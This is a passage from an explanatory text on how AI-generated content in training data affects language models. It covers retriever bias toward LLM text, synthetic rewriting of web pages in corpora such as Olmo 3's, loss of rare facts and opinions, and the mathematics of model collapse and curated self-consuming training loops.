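More researchers have tested the systems that find passages for a search engine or a chatbot. These don't choose training text, but they affect which pages people read and quote. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 such systems on 14 collections, each containing human passages and AI versions with the same meaning. The score was the weighted share of human passages in the top five results minus the weighted share of AI passages, so −0.1 means that AI supplied 55% and people 45%.

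Five of the systems had learned mainly from search queries paired with passages that people had marked as relevant. All 70 of their scores favoured AI text, 61 of them significantly. The other eight systems gave mixed results, and some strongly favoured human text. Three systems without this kind of training all moved towards AI text after the researchers trained them on MS MARCO, a standard set of marked passages. On one collection, Contriever went from 0.28 in favour of human passages to almost even.

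*Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (Xion and Nejdl, 2026) found much the same with different experiments. Retrieval systems without supervised training had no consistent preference between human and AI text, but training on MS MARCO made them favour AI text. Training them on AI-written passages produced a strong preference for such passages. That is a concern because future training sets will probably contain more AI text, whether or not anyone intends it.

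MS MARCO dates from 2016, so its passages can't have taught the systems to recognise text from modern chatbots. Huang and colleagues suggest that the passages marked as relevant were more fluent and used more specific words than the rest, and that AI text has the same qualities. However, the two measures they used correlated only weakly with the systems' scores, and Xion and Nejdl found that a related measure predicted relevance hardly better than chance. The evidence that training causes the preference for AI text is stronger than the evidence about which exact feature the systems respond to.

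Developers can reduce a search system's bias toward AI text without giving up good search. Huang and colleagues reduced it by choosing training examples so that fluency no longer separated relevant passages from irrelevant ones. They also reduced it in finished systems by removing the part of the numerical representation that encoded the difference.

### Rewriting web pages before training

Some developers now have a model rewrite web text before they train on it. *Recycling the Web* (2025) describes taking pages that a filter had discarded, asking a model to improve each one, and mixing the results with an equal amount of ordinary web text. The trained model performed better overall. However, the corpus contains the model's version of each discarded page, and a reader of the corpus can't tell which details the model added or dropped.

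The gains from rewriting training text can be large in technical subjects. Olmo 3's developers had a model rewrite web pages about mathematics and trained briefly on the result. The score on a test of school-level word problems rose by 27.4 points, although some of that may come from the extra training. *Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code* (2025) compared rewriting computer code with using a model's scores to filter it. Filtering with the model's scores improved results by less than a point over a simpler filter. Rewriting improved them much more and needed only 22% more computing power.

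Rewriting training text doesn't always improve a model. The Olmo 3 developers tested several kinds of synthetic text from Nemotron-CC, a corpus by the chip company Nvidia. Question-and-answer pairs improved the model, but the other kinds, including condensed pages and lists of extracted knowledge, did worse than natural text, so the developers left them out. Developers can check the answers in code and mathematics, but they have no such test for a rewritten account of someone's childhood, and a benchmark score wouldn't reveal what the rewrite had left out.

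The share of synthetic text, including rewritten text, in a recent corpus depends on the stage of training. Olmo 3's developers describe its main corpus of 5.9 trillion tokens as natural data, although some of the web pages in it are presumably AI-written. A second stage uses 100 billion tokens of selected material, about 57% of it from sources labelled synthetic. These sources make up only about 1% of the two stages combined, but they probably have more influence than their share suggests, because they come late in training and the developers chose them to improve particular abilities.

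The second stage of Olmo 3's training includes 5.9 billion tokens of multiple-choice questions that GPT-4o mini made from Reddit discussions on academic subjects. It also includes 3 billion tokens of questions and answers that another model wrote about Wikipedia passages. The main corpus takes 2.5 billion tokens directly from Wikipedia and Wikibooks. Olmo 3 therefore trained on more tokens of AI-generated questions and answers about Wikipedia than of Wikipedia itself, not counting any copies elsewhere on the web.

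A training corpus can leave out nearly all text generated by language models. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes a corpus built from 30 sources of openly licensed and public-domain text. It avoids datasets generated by language models because nobody has settled how such text can be licensed. Two models trained on the corpus performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which were already old by 2025. Selecting by licence has its own bias, since patents, court decisions and parliamentary debates are free to use, while most personal web pages carry no open licence.

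### From frequency to knowledge

A model is more likely to learn a fact that appears often in its training corpus. Suppose a model gives the right name a probability of 1% whenever a sentence calls for the name of a certain village's doctor. Raising that to 90% would lower the loss by log(0.9 ÷ 0.01), or about 4.5, each time the sentence appears. The total reduction is 13.5 if the fact appears three times and 13,500 if it appears 3,000 times. Because a model has a limited number of parameters, training tends to use them for the more common fact first.

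Filtering is more likely to remove a fact entirely if few pages mention it. If three pages mention the doctor and each has a one-in-three chance of passing the final selection, all three will be lost about 30% of the time. The true figure is probably higher, because pages about one village may well share the features that a classifier penalises. A fact on 100 such pages would almost certainly survive on some of them.

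Removing copies also changes these counts, though less obviously. If a thousand sites copy a paragraph word for word, it counts once, but a thousand different versions of it all count. Having that many versions used to be a reasonable sign that many people had taken the trouble to write about something. A chatbot can now produce a thousand versions in an afternoon. A filter for exact copies would keep them all, though a filter for near-copies might remove some.

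Results for Olmo 3 and its predecessor, Olmo 2, show how these choices might affect what a model knows. The table gives scores out of 100 for the 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of each model.

| Test | Olmo 2, 7B | Olmo 3, 7B | Olmo 2, 32B | Olmo 3, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 41.7 | 54.7 | 53.9 | 61.9 |
| Code | 10.4 | 30.7 | 20.5 | 39.7 |
| Jeopardy quiz questions | 70.8 | 60.4 | 79.1 | 75.3 |
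| Natural Questions (real search queries) | 37.4 | 32.6 | 51.4 | 49.0 |
| Questions about a supplied passage | 91.5 | 93.5 | 94.0 | 94.5 |

The newer models are much better at mathematics and code but worse at recalling facts, and the smaller one lost 10 points on Jeopardy. This would be expected if the new corpus led the models to use more of their capacity for technical text, though other changes between the versions may also have contributed. A developer who checked only the mathematics and code scores would have missed the decline in factual recall.

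How much a model recalls from its training text also depends on its size. The larger Olmo 3 model scored 16 points higher than the smaller one on Natural Questions after training on almost the same text, but only one point higher when the answer was in a passage it was given. The smaller model can use a supplied passage about as well but recalls less from training. Even the larger model often fails to produce an answer it can recognise. It scored 49 on Natural Questions when it had to supply the answer and 78 when it could choose from a list, although guessing accounts for some of that gap. A wrong answer is therefore weak evidence that a fact was missing from the training text.

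### The range of opinion

To represent a public, a model has to produce many different answers, rather than the one right answer needed to recall a fact. Tripto and colleagues compared human comments on nearly 7,500 YouTube videos about news, technology and popular culture with comments written by 35 language models from nine developers. The human comments on a video were consistently more varied in meaning, wording and tone.

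Comments from a single model were the least varied, and making its output more random hardly helped. Using about 15 models per video increased the variety, as did telling the models which subjects and attitudes to cover. The models' comments still varied less than the human ones, even though the researchers had taken most of those subjects and attitudes from the human comments. The gap was about the same for newer videos, for which a language model proposed the subjects.

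The difference in variety between AI and human comments is hard to see in a small sample. People who looked at ten comments per video rated the best AI sets about as diverse as the human ones, though less natural. As the researchers added more comments, the AI sets lost variety faster than the human ones. A chatbot asked for five views on a subject may give a good answer, but it will mostly repeat the same views if asked for 400 to represent a public.

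The study measured variety, not whether each view had its proper share. It also can't show whether the variety was lost when developers chose the training text or later, when they trained the models to be helpful. The human comments came from the top-ranked ones on each video, after the researchers had removed toxic comments, so the full range of what people wrote was probably wider still.

### A model of 1930

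Models trained only on old text offer another way to study what models learn from a record, because historians already know a lot about what the record left out. One of these "vintage" models is talkie, which Nick Levine, Alec Radford and David Duvenaud trained on English text from before 1931. *The Archive is Not a Toy*, by Polay, Farr and Jack, describes and criticises the project. Polay and Jack are doctoral students in history, and Farr is a doctoral student in computer science who works on archives.

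The makers say they wanted to test whether a language model can predict events that happened after its training text ends. If it can, we might be able to learn something about our own future from current models. They chose the cutoff date largely because older works have "almost zero legal headaches". They trained the model on books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They released it with a chatbot that they advertised as "an LM from 1930".

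The critics object most strongly to the choice of text. Published English writing from the period comes disproportionately from white, male and well-off authors. Much of what other people wrote never reached print, and libraries have digitised only part of what did. Farr says she raised these problems with Levine and Radford five months before the release and that they showed only vague interest. The release announcement lists the problems as limitations and says the team plans to work with historians.

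When the critics asked talkie whether it would let a Black professor teach its child, it answered no and argued for segregation. Many people in 1930 would have given that answer, and a model that never gave it would also misrepresent the period. But plenty of Black parents would have answered differently, and the chatbot replies as "I" without indicating whose opinion it is repeating. One reply also can't show how often talkie gives this answer. To find out, someone would have to ask the question many times and compare the answers with what historians know from other sources.

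The makers did not want to train the model to avoid such answers, which they described as putting a thumb on the scale. The critics reply that the makers had already done that by choosing the corpus. After the release, the makers added a filter from the Qwen3Guard family, which hides some messages behind a button marked "Show it anyway". Stranisci and colleagues included a Qwen3Guard model in their audit and found that it flagged mentions of transgender people more often than mentions of cisgender people, so a modern bias now affects which parts of an already biased record users see first.

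Polay and colleagues want the makers to publish their list of sources and to design future models with archivists. The list would help show whether a missing view was absent from print in 1930 or only from the collections that libraries have scanned. A stronger test would be to train a second model on the same text plus letters and diaries, and compare the two models. That is difficult for now because most handwritten sources digitised by libraries have not yet been transcribed.

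## What happens when models train on earlier models' output

Olmo 3 learned partly from questions and answers that other models had written, and presumably from chatbot-written web pages too. Its output can end up on the web and then in a later model's training data. If this repeats, errors could build up from one generation of models to the next and lead to model collapse. Researchers disagree about whether this will happen, partly because they use "model collapse" to mean several different things.

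### Definitions of model collapse

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known definition of model collapse, a degenerative process in which the output of one generation of models pollutes the training data of the next. In early collapse, a model starts to lose the tail of the distribution, which holds rare cases such as uncommon opinions or diseases. In late collapse, its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often varies much less.

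In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers on the subject. Some define it as a rise in a model's average error on real data, but they differ on whether any rise counts, only a catastrophic one, or only one that continues forever. Under others, a model has collapsed if its output loses variety, blurs distinct groups together, drops rare cases, or contains things that would never occur in real data. Another definition is that extra training data no longer improves the model as much as it should.

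These definitions can lead to opposite conclusions about the same graph. In 2023, Sina Alemohammad and colleagues repeatedly trained an image generator on a growing mixture of real and generated faces. Its error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. They called this collapse because the error had risen. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues replied that it showed a way to avoid collapse, because the error had stopped rising.

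### Fitting a bell curve to its own samples

The simplest case involves a single measurement, such as height. The first model fits a Gaussian, or bell curve, to n real heights by estimating their mean and variance (the average squared distance from the mean). Each later model fits a Gaussian only to n new heights drawn from the previous model's curve.

The maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance, which is the value that makes the observed heights most probable, is the average squared distance from the sample's own mean, x̄. It tends to be slightly too low, because x̄ is closer to the sample than the true mean μ is:

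**average of (x − μ)² = average of (x − x̄)² + (x̄ − μ)²**

If the true variance is σ², the left side has an expected value of σ² and the last term has an expected value of σ² ÷ n. That leaves σ²(1 − 1/n) for the estimate. Each round starts from the previous round's curve, so the same factor applies again:

**expected variance after t rounds = σ² × (1 − 1/n)ᵗ**

With 100 heights per round, the expected variance halves about every 69 rounds. With a million, halving takes about 693,000 rounds.

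Statisticians often correct the estimate by dividing by n − 1 instead of n, which keeps the expected variance at σ² in every round. Even so, Shumailov and colleagues proved that the variance shrinks to zero with probability 1. Each round multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, but equal percentage rises and falls don't cancel out. A 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves 99% of the original variance. The variance therefore shrinks in most runs, while a few runs with very large variances keep the average up. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that researchers should judge collapse by a single run, because developers can't afford to train many series of models and average them.

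The mean also drifts, because each sample's mean differs a little from that of the curve it came from. With the corrected estimate, the expected squared drift after t rounds is tσ² ÷ n, which grows without limit. With the maximum-likelihood estimate, the shrinking variance slows the drift, and its expected square never exceeds σ². So under one common definition, whether this model collapses depends on whether the statistician divides by n or by n − 1. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that in Shumailov and colleagues' proof, which uses the corrected estimate, the error grows without limit because the mean drifts. The tail is also lost, but that doesn't cause the growing error.

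### How a rare category disappears

Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 documents, each stating one opinion, and only one document states a particular opinion, giving it a share of 0.001. A model learns exactly how common each opinion is and writes 1,000 new documents by sampling at those rates. The chance that none of them states the rare opinion is (1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37. If that happens and the next model learns only from the new documents, it gives the opinion a probability of zero, and later models trained the same way cannot recover it.

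| Rounds | Chance that the opinion has disappeared |
|---|---|
| 1 | 37% |
| 2 | 53% |
| 5 | 73% |
| 10 | 84% |
| No limit | 99.9% |

The model in this example makes no mistakes and is not biased against the opinion. The opinion's average share over many runs stays at 0.001, because it becomes more common in the runs where it survives. If the corpus started with 100 opinions this rare, about 37 would disappear in the first round and 73 within five. The surviving opinions would tend to become more common, so anyone who measured only the total share of these opinions could miss the loss.

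A larger corpus helps preserve an opinion only if it contains more documents that state it. Even in a corpus of a trillion documents, an opinion stated in just one has a 37% chance of disappearing in the first round. An opinion stated in ten documents would almost certainly survive that round, but would have about an 18% chance of disappearing within ten rounds.

Keeping some of the original documents makes the loss reversible. If each new corpus included 100 documents chosen at random from the original 1,000, a lost opinion would have a 10% chance of returning each round.

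### The 2024 language-model experiment

Shumailov and colleagues tested these ideas on OPT-125m, a Meta language model with 125 million parameters, tiny by current standards. They first trained it further on a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then split the articles into 64-token passages and used the resulting model to generate a 64-token continuation of each, which produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next model on that dataset, used it to generate another, and so on. They ran the whole series five times.

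They measured each model's perplexity on real Wikipedia text. A perplexity of 34 is equivalent to choosing the next token from 34 equally likely options, so lower is better. Training on the real articles reduced perplexity from 115 to 34. When later models trained without any original text, performance worsened "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". These figures could be perplexities or increases in perplexity, but either way the later models remained well below 115. Schaeffer and colleagues, who examined an earlier version of the experiment, note that perplexity levelled off at 12.5 to 50% above the first model's.

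In a second series, each round kept a random 10% of the original data, and performance fell only slightly. These models also made ten passes through their data instead of five, so keeping original data may not explain all of the improvement.

The samples were more alarming than the scores. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model wrote about churches. The fifth-generation model produced a long list of languages, and the ninth-generation model listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Later models produced more text to which the first model assigned high probability, but also some that it would never have produced. Discouraging repetition didn't help, and perplexity doubled compared with the original.

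Shumailov and colleagues attribute collapse to three sources of error:

- **Statistical approximation error** arises because each dataset is finite. It removed the rare opinion in the example above, and it shrinks as datasets grow.
- **Functional expressivity error** arises when a model cannot represent the data. If a town is split into two camps, a single bell curve may place most residents in the middle, where few of them are.
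- **Functional approximation error** comes from the training procedure, which may favour some solutions over others even with unlimited data.

The models generated text with beam search, which probably made matters worse because it keeps the most probable continuations and so removes unusual wording faster than random sampling would. Similarly, Gerstgrasser and colleagues later found that error grew faster when their models generated text with less randomness.

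### Replacing old data or adding to it

In the replace regime, each generation's data discards what came before. In the accumulate regime, the new data joins the old. Gerstgrasser and colleagues compared the two using a linear model, which predicts a number from d inputs. Each round adds T examples, whose answers contain random noise with variance σ². The expected error after n rounds is:

**replace: c × n**

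**accumulate: c × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²), which never exceeds c × π²/6**

Here c = σ²d ÷ (T − d − 1) is the expected error of the first model, which trains on real data. Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues had already derived the result for replacement. With accumulation, the third batch makes up a third of the data when it is added, so its noise moves the model a third as far. The error is squared, so the batch contributes a ninth as much.

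The table gives the error as a multiple of c. In the middle column, each model trains only on the previous model's output, but the dataset is as large as it would be under accumulation.

| Rounds | Replace | Replace with a growing dataset | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | About 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | About 5.2 | 1.63 |
| No limit | Unlimited | Unlimited | 1.64 |

A larger dataset slows the growth in error, but the growth stops only if the old data is kept. Even then, the error levels off 64% higher than at the start, which would count as collapse if the term covers any increase in error.

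Experiments with neural networks gave broadly similar results. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained small language models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Test error rose when they replaced the training stories with model output each round, and stayed level or fell when they added the output to the earlier stories. However, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories at a kindergarten reading level, so the experiment can't show whether unusual human opinions would survive.

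The results were less reassuring in their experiment with photographs of celebrities' faces, where error rose slowly even when data accumulated, and the generated faces became less varied. The faces still differed in major ways, such as gender, but no longer seemed to include details such as glasses and accessories.

#### Why researchers reached different conclusions

Shumailov and colleagues' mathematical model discards all earlier data, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues' keeps all of it, so their results don't contradict each other. They also define model collapse differently, and a model can lose rare cases while its average error stays within a fixed limit.

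Pessimistic accounts of collapse often omit these conditions. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) states that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse and that researchers generally consider it irreversible. Collapse may well be irreversible for a model whose original data is lost, but a developer who kept that data can train a new model on it.

The claim about small proportions has some mathematical support. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof by Dohmatob and colleagues that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. This outcome is much milder than the one in the jackrabbit example, since a model that stops improving could still be very good. It resembles the AI note-takers' shared error, which remained however many records were averaged.

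### How much new human text is enough

Reports from 2026 seem to disagree about how much human text prevents collapse. In *The internet is full of AI slop*, Caswell (2026) reported for Tom's Guide that even tiny amounts may be enough. But *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) cites evidence that adding a small, fixed proportion is not enough. Both could be right, because whether errors eventually disappear is a separate question from how long that takes.

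Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, answer both questions for a Gaussian. Each round adds a batch of samples to a growing pool. Some come from the real distribution and the rest from the current model, and the next fit treats them all alike. The model converges to the truth if, and only if, this sum is infinite:

**sum over all rounds of (real share of the new batch × new batch's share of the pool)**

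If all batches are the same size, the tenth makes up about a tenth of the pool when it arrives, and the hundredth about a hundredth. If 1% of every batch is real, the real data's shares of the pool on arrival add up to roughly 0.01 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which grows without limit, so the error eventually disappears. The real share of each batch can also fall towards zero, if it falls slowly enough. The sum is still infinite if the share falls in proportion to 1 ÷ ln t, where t is the round number, but if it falls in proportion to 1 ÷ √t, the sum is finite and the model settles on a wrong answer.

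"Eventually" can be a very long time. The next table shows how much an already large pool must grow to halve the expected squared error in the mean.

| Synthetic share of new data | Growth needed to halve the error |
|---|---|
| Less than 50% | 2 times |
| 75% | 4 times |
| 90% | 32 times |
| 99% | About 10¹⁵ times |

Although 1% real data is enough in theory, it is useless in practice. Without new real data, the expected squared error stays between one and two times that of the first fit. A developer who keeps the original corpus and adds only synthetic text would therefore limit the error but never correct the mistakes in that corpus.

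The results also show when identifying AI-written text is useful. If less than half of the new data is synthetic, removing it brings only a limited gain. With 90 to 95% synthetic data and a pool of a million samples, removing it helps about as much as having a thousand times more real data. Graphite's estimate that AI wrote nearly half of new English-language articles is close to the 50% threshold. However, Turgeman and Tirer derived that threshold for the mean of a Gaussian, so it may not apply exactly to a language model.

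#### Fresh data without the old

New human data can limit errors even if nobody keeps the old data. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan, 2026) studies diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. In each round, a share f of the training data is fresh and the rest comes from the current model. If the errors in each round are small, the effect of an error from m rounds ago is multiplied by (1 − f)²ᵐ. An error from ten rounds ago keeps about 12% of its original effect with 10% fresh data, and less than a millionth with 50%.

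In a test on simulated data, models trained on 10% fresh data had drifted far from the original distribution after 20 rounds. Those trained on 50% had drifted moderately, and those trained on 90% stayed stable.

*Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) found that some detail is lost even if every model learns perfectly. Diffusion models usually stop just before removing all the noise, because the last step is numerically unstable, and this leaves a slight blur. Training each model on the previous one's output compounds the blur until the output settles into a stable but less detailed distribution. Fine structure fades much more than broad structure, and two neighbouring groups can merge in the samples that have been through the most rounds. Developers can prevent the blur from building up by stopping closer to the end of the noise removal in each new generation. Most language models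 don't generate text this way, so they don't have this particular problem.

### Several models learning from one another

Real corpora contain output from many companies' models. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) argues that using different models helps preserve knowledge. But using several models doesn't help if none of them has access to a reliable source.

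*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) represents models and data sources as points in a diagram, with an arrow from each source to every model that learns from it. Sources that never change, such as a body of human data or a model that no longer trains, count as stable. In the paper, a model collapses if its error becomes unboundedly worse than it would have been with the same amount of real data.

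In one example, three models learn only from one another, and all three collapse because none of their data traces back to a stable source. A fourth model learns from human data and from one of the three. It also collapses, even if most of its data is human, because the error in the rest keeps growing. A model that learns entirely from another model's output can still avoid collapse if all its sources, direct and indirect, trace back to stable ones.

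A whole group of models can collapse because one of them starts training on another's output. Suppose several models learn from an older model that no longer trains, and none of them collapses. If the older model starts training again, on the output of one of its students, it is no longer a stable source, and it collapses along with all the models that learn from it.

These results apply to unlimited rounds of training in which every source keeps supplying at least a minimum share of a model's data. A developer could break the chain by removing a bad source or returning to an older corpus. A stable source may also be wrong, since a frozen model never corrects its errors. Still, the study suggests that a company should ask what data trained the model that generated a synthetic dataset, as well as what share of the corpus is synthetic.

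### Which regime real training resembles

Real training is closer to accumulating data than to replacing it. Existing web text remains available after a model is trained, and Olmo 3's developers drew on many past snapshots of the web. Schaeffer and colleagues note that leading laboratories already hold text from before chatbots were common. Meta's training data grew from 1.4 trillion tokens for its first Llama models to 15 trillion for Llama 3. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes keeping real human data in the training mixture as the standard defence against collapse.

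However, developers train on only a small part of the data they collect. Schaeffer and colleagues wrote in 2025 that error also appears to stabilise when developers accumulate data and train on a sample of it, but nobody had proved this at the time.

Deliberate synthetic data is also less like the replace regime than its volume suggests. Other developers' models wrote much of the synthetic text in Olmo 3's second training stage, and those models had learned largely from human text. Wu and colleagues' results suggest that such a mixture can be safe as long as the models that write it have good sources. But even if every source is good, a preference in how developers select text can push a corpus in one direction.

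Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that catastrophic failure is unlikely under realistic conditions. They calculate that if models repeatedly resampled a fixed set of outcomes, the number of rounds before only one outcome remained would be proportional to the dataset's size multiplied by its variety. With about a quadrillion tokens of text available, people could train trillions of models before they noticed the start of total collapse. Schaeffer also co-wrote the paper by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, so this isn't an independent endorsement of accumulation. But models have kept improving dramatically while AI-written text has spread across the web, which fits the conclusion.

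The corpus in the earlier example would take a very long time to shrink to a single opinion, but about a third of its rarest opinions would disappear in the first round. Schaeffer and colleagues expect models to lose some of the rare cases in real data, though they say it is unclear how much and how quickly. They also know of no work that connects this loss to whether data is replaced or accumulated, so the reassuring results on average error don't show whether accumulating data would prevent it.

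#### Old text and new subjects

The mathematical results above assume that the distribution of human text stays the same, so that text from 2015 remains a good guide to what people would write today. That is reasonable for grammar and the history of Rome, but not for a road planned in 2027, a new disease or new slang. An old corpus contains nothing about these subjects, and if AI writes most of the first accounts, later models will have little human text about them to learn from.

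Even when a corpus accumulates as a whole, newer text may replace older text in some parts of it. This happens when a board keeps only its AI-drafted minutes and, on a smaller scale, when Olmo 3's developers keep only the newest of several near-identical pages. Training is therefore most like the replace regime for recent events with few surviving original records, even at a company with an excellent collection of older text.

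### Good performance and a distorted picture of people

A model can score well on tests and still misrepresent people, because tests usually measure average error. Suppose 1% of residents hold a certain view, but the model gives it a probability of 0.5%. This halves the group's apparent size. Yet the model's average loss would rise by only about 3.5% on predictions of a resident's view, and those predictions might make up a tiny fraction of a general test.

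*SynthSentry* (2026), a paper on detecting synthetic training data, cites earlier findings that repeated training can make a model less factually accurate while it remains fluent. It also cites theoretical work suggesting that collapse removes the rare cases in the tail of the distribution rather than shrinking every part equally. A fluent model that has lost the tail could still answer most people's questions well, and few users would know enough about the missing cases to notice.

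Learning from other models can improve performance while reducing variety. Wu and colleagues describe an earlier study suggesting that linear models that all learned from one another could become more accurate and more alike. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* offers another hopeful case, in which successive generations settle on a structured set of data instead of degrading. More structure may make a language easier to learn, but a model that regularised every dialect would misrepresent how people speak.

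Repeated training may also affect how models portray particular groups. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) examines social bias in language models trained repeatedly on synthetic biographies. It compares them with models trained repeatedly on human-written biographies, which is a useful control because repeated training could change a model's biases even without synthetic text.

Distortion can occur without repeated training. In the earlier retention chain, a group's share of statements fell from 10% to 4.4% before any model trained on them. A model that learned the 4.4% share perfectly would show no sign of collapse, and it would score well on test documents drawn from the same corpus because the group would be underrepresented there too. To find the error, a developer would need evidence from outside the corpus, such as a survey of the residents.

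## How repeated selection removes rare cases

In the calculations so far, each model's output went into the next training set unfiltered. In practice, people or software often choose which outputs to keep. Image generators such as Midjourney offer four pictures for each request, and the user enlarges a favourite. JourneyDB, a public collection of these pictures, contains only the enlarged ones, so a model trained on it learns nothing from the rejected three.

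In the earlier example of 1,000 documents, a rare opinion disappeared by chance, and its average share over many runs stayed the same. But if selection slightly disfavors the opinion, its average share falls every round, even in a larger corpus.

### Keeping the favourite each time

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out what happens when this choice is repeated. A model produces several candidates, a chooser keeps one, and the next model trains only on the winners. Each candidate's chance of winning is proportional to its appeal. With a very large number of candidates, one round has this effect:

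**new share = old share × (appeal of the item ÷ average appeal of all output)**

The average rises as appealing items spread, so an item that was gaining ground early on can start to lose it later.

Suppose half the accounts of a flood are tidy and half are rambling, and choosers favour the tidy ones by 1.2 to 1, or about 55% to 45%. Few people would notice that preference in a single round. After ten rounds, tidy accounts outnumber rambling ones by 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2 to 1, and rambling accounts make up 14% of the total. After twenty rounds, they make up 2.5%. Offering fewer candidates slows the process. If the chooser picks from only two at a time, rambling accounts still make up about 29% after ten rounds.

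Ferbach and colleagues proved that the loop eventually leaves only the most appealing items the first model could produce. They also showed that, when there are many candidates to choose from, the loop has the same effect as a standard method of training models on human ratings. That method normally includes a restraint that keeps the model close to its starting point, but the equivalent restraint in the loop weakens with every round.

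Researchers tested repeated selection on an image generator trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. In each round they generated 50,000 pictures and kept 2,500. When the selection favoured aeroplanes, aeroplanes came to dominate the output. In a second test, the selection favoured whichever pictures a classifier was most confident about, regardless of class. The classes' shares still became steadily more unequal, because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. A quality filter could likewise make the representation of groups of people more unequal, even if its makers never considered those groups.

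### What fresh human data changes

Suppose that in the flood example, part of each round's training data is new human testimony, half of it tidy and half rambling. The rest is selected model output, as before.

| Fresh share of each round's data | Rambling accounts after 10 rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 0% |
| 10% | 27% | 23% |
| 25% | 38% | 38% |
| 50% | 46% | 46% |

Even 10% fresh data keeps the rambling accounts from disappearing, but no amount short of 100% brings them back to half. Ferbach and colleagues found the same general pattern: with real data in every round, the output stays more appealing than the real data, but its distance from the real data is limited. Their proof of that limit applies only if selected output makes up less than 1/K of the training data, where K is the number of candidates. With four candidates, as on Midjourney, that means less than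 a quarter. The loop may well be stable above this threshold too, since the classes in the CIFAR-10 experiment stayed roughly equal when a third of the data was selected output.

In *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output*, Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf (2023) repeatedly trained language models on generated logical expressions, because software can check whether these are correct. The answers stayed correct but became less varied, and fresh data slowed this decline but did not stop it. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) finds that adding a limited amount of real data is not enough to stop people selecting the training data from deliberately pushing a model off course.

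The people who make the selections may also be unrepresentative. Ferbach and colleagues cite a warning from the makers of one collection of rated images that its raters came mostly from rich, educated, Western societies.

### Choosers who know only part of the picture

Selection can remove rare cases without targeting them. Suppose a hospital that treats mostly adults trains a model on synthetic patient records, keeping only those that most resemble its own patients. It will tend to reject a realistic record of a sick child because few of its real records look similar.

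*When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du et al., 2026) shows that this kind of selection can cause collapse even if nobody throws away old data. In the paper's mathematical model, each round fits a bell curve to all the data collected so far, generates new samples, and adds only those closest to a fixed target. Accumulating data without selection keeps the variety from vanishing, but with selection the average moves to the target and the variety shrinks to zero. The original data stays in the pool but becomes an ever smaller part of it, and the new samples always vary less than the pool they came from.

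The decline is fast at first and then slow. After t rounds, the remaining variance is at most proportional to 1 ÷ tᵠ, where φ is larger if selection is stricter. If φ were 0.5, the variance would halve each time the number of rounds quadrupled. Complete collapse could therefore take a very long time, but much of the variety would be lost early. The result assumes that no new real data arrives after the start, which would be unusual for a working hospital.

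As a partial remedy, Qiao and colleagues had several institutions build a shared reference without exchanging their raw data. Selecting data by comparison with this reference preserved more variety than using one institution's data for the comparison. The shared reference can't help with patients none of the institutions has treated.

Software increasingly makes these selections, and it may favor some kinds of text over others. In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025), two Llama models used as judges preferred synthetic summaries to human ones. Further training reduced this preference, especially when the training text was human, but it remained strong in the larger model. If a judge like this selected the flood testimony, human accounts could be filtered out as the rambling ones were.

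### A category can survive while its typical members disappear

Counting how often a category appears can miss a loss within it. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, repeatedly trained an image generator on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, shoes and bags. Each training set mixed fresh real pictures with the previous model's output, some of which the researchers had distorted with random noise. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the output as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share.

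The noise caused both changes. It altered some other items enough that they counted as bags, and it blurred real bags into less typical ones. A biased chooser differs from random noise, but it could affect testimony in the same way. The earlier study of African American Language found that many texts with features of the dialect were probably not by native speakers. A corpus builder who counted these texts without checking who wrote them might conclude that the dialect was well represented.

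Zhang and colleagues mainly wanted to predict such losses without running every series of models in full. They trained models for a single generation on many different mixtures, measured how each one responded, and combined the results to calculate the risk after six generations. In simple two-dimensional tests, the predictions for nine of ten types of model were off by about 3 to 6 percentage points on average. The predictions for the tenth were off by 16 points because its behaviour changed from round to round, a problem that a short trial run revealed. The training sets had only 128 examples. The researchers also had to define the rare category in advance, so developers can't use the method to look for a loss that nobody has thought of.

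### Bias over successive generations

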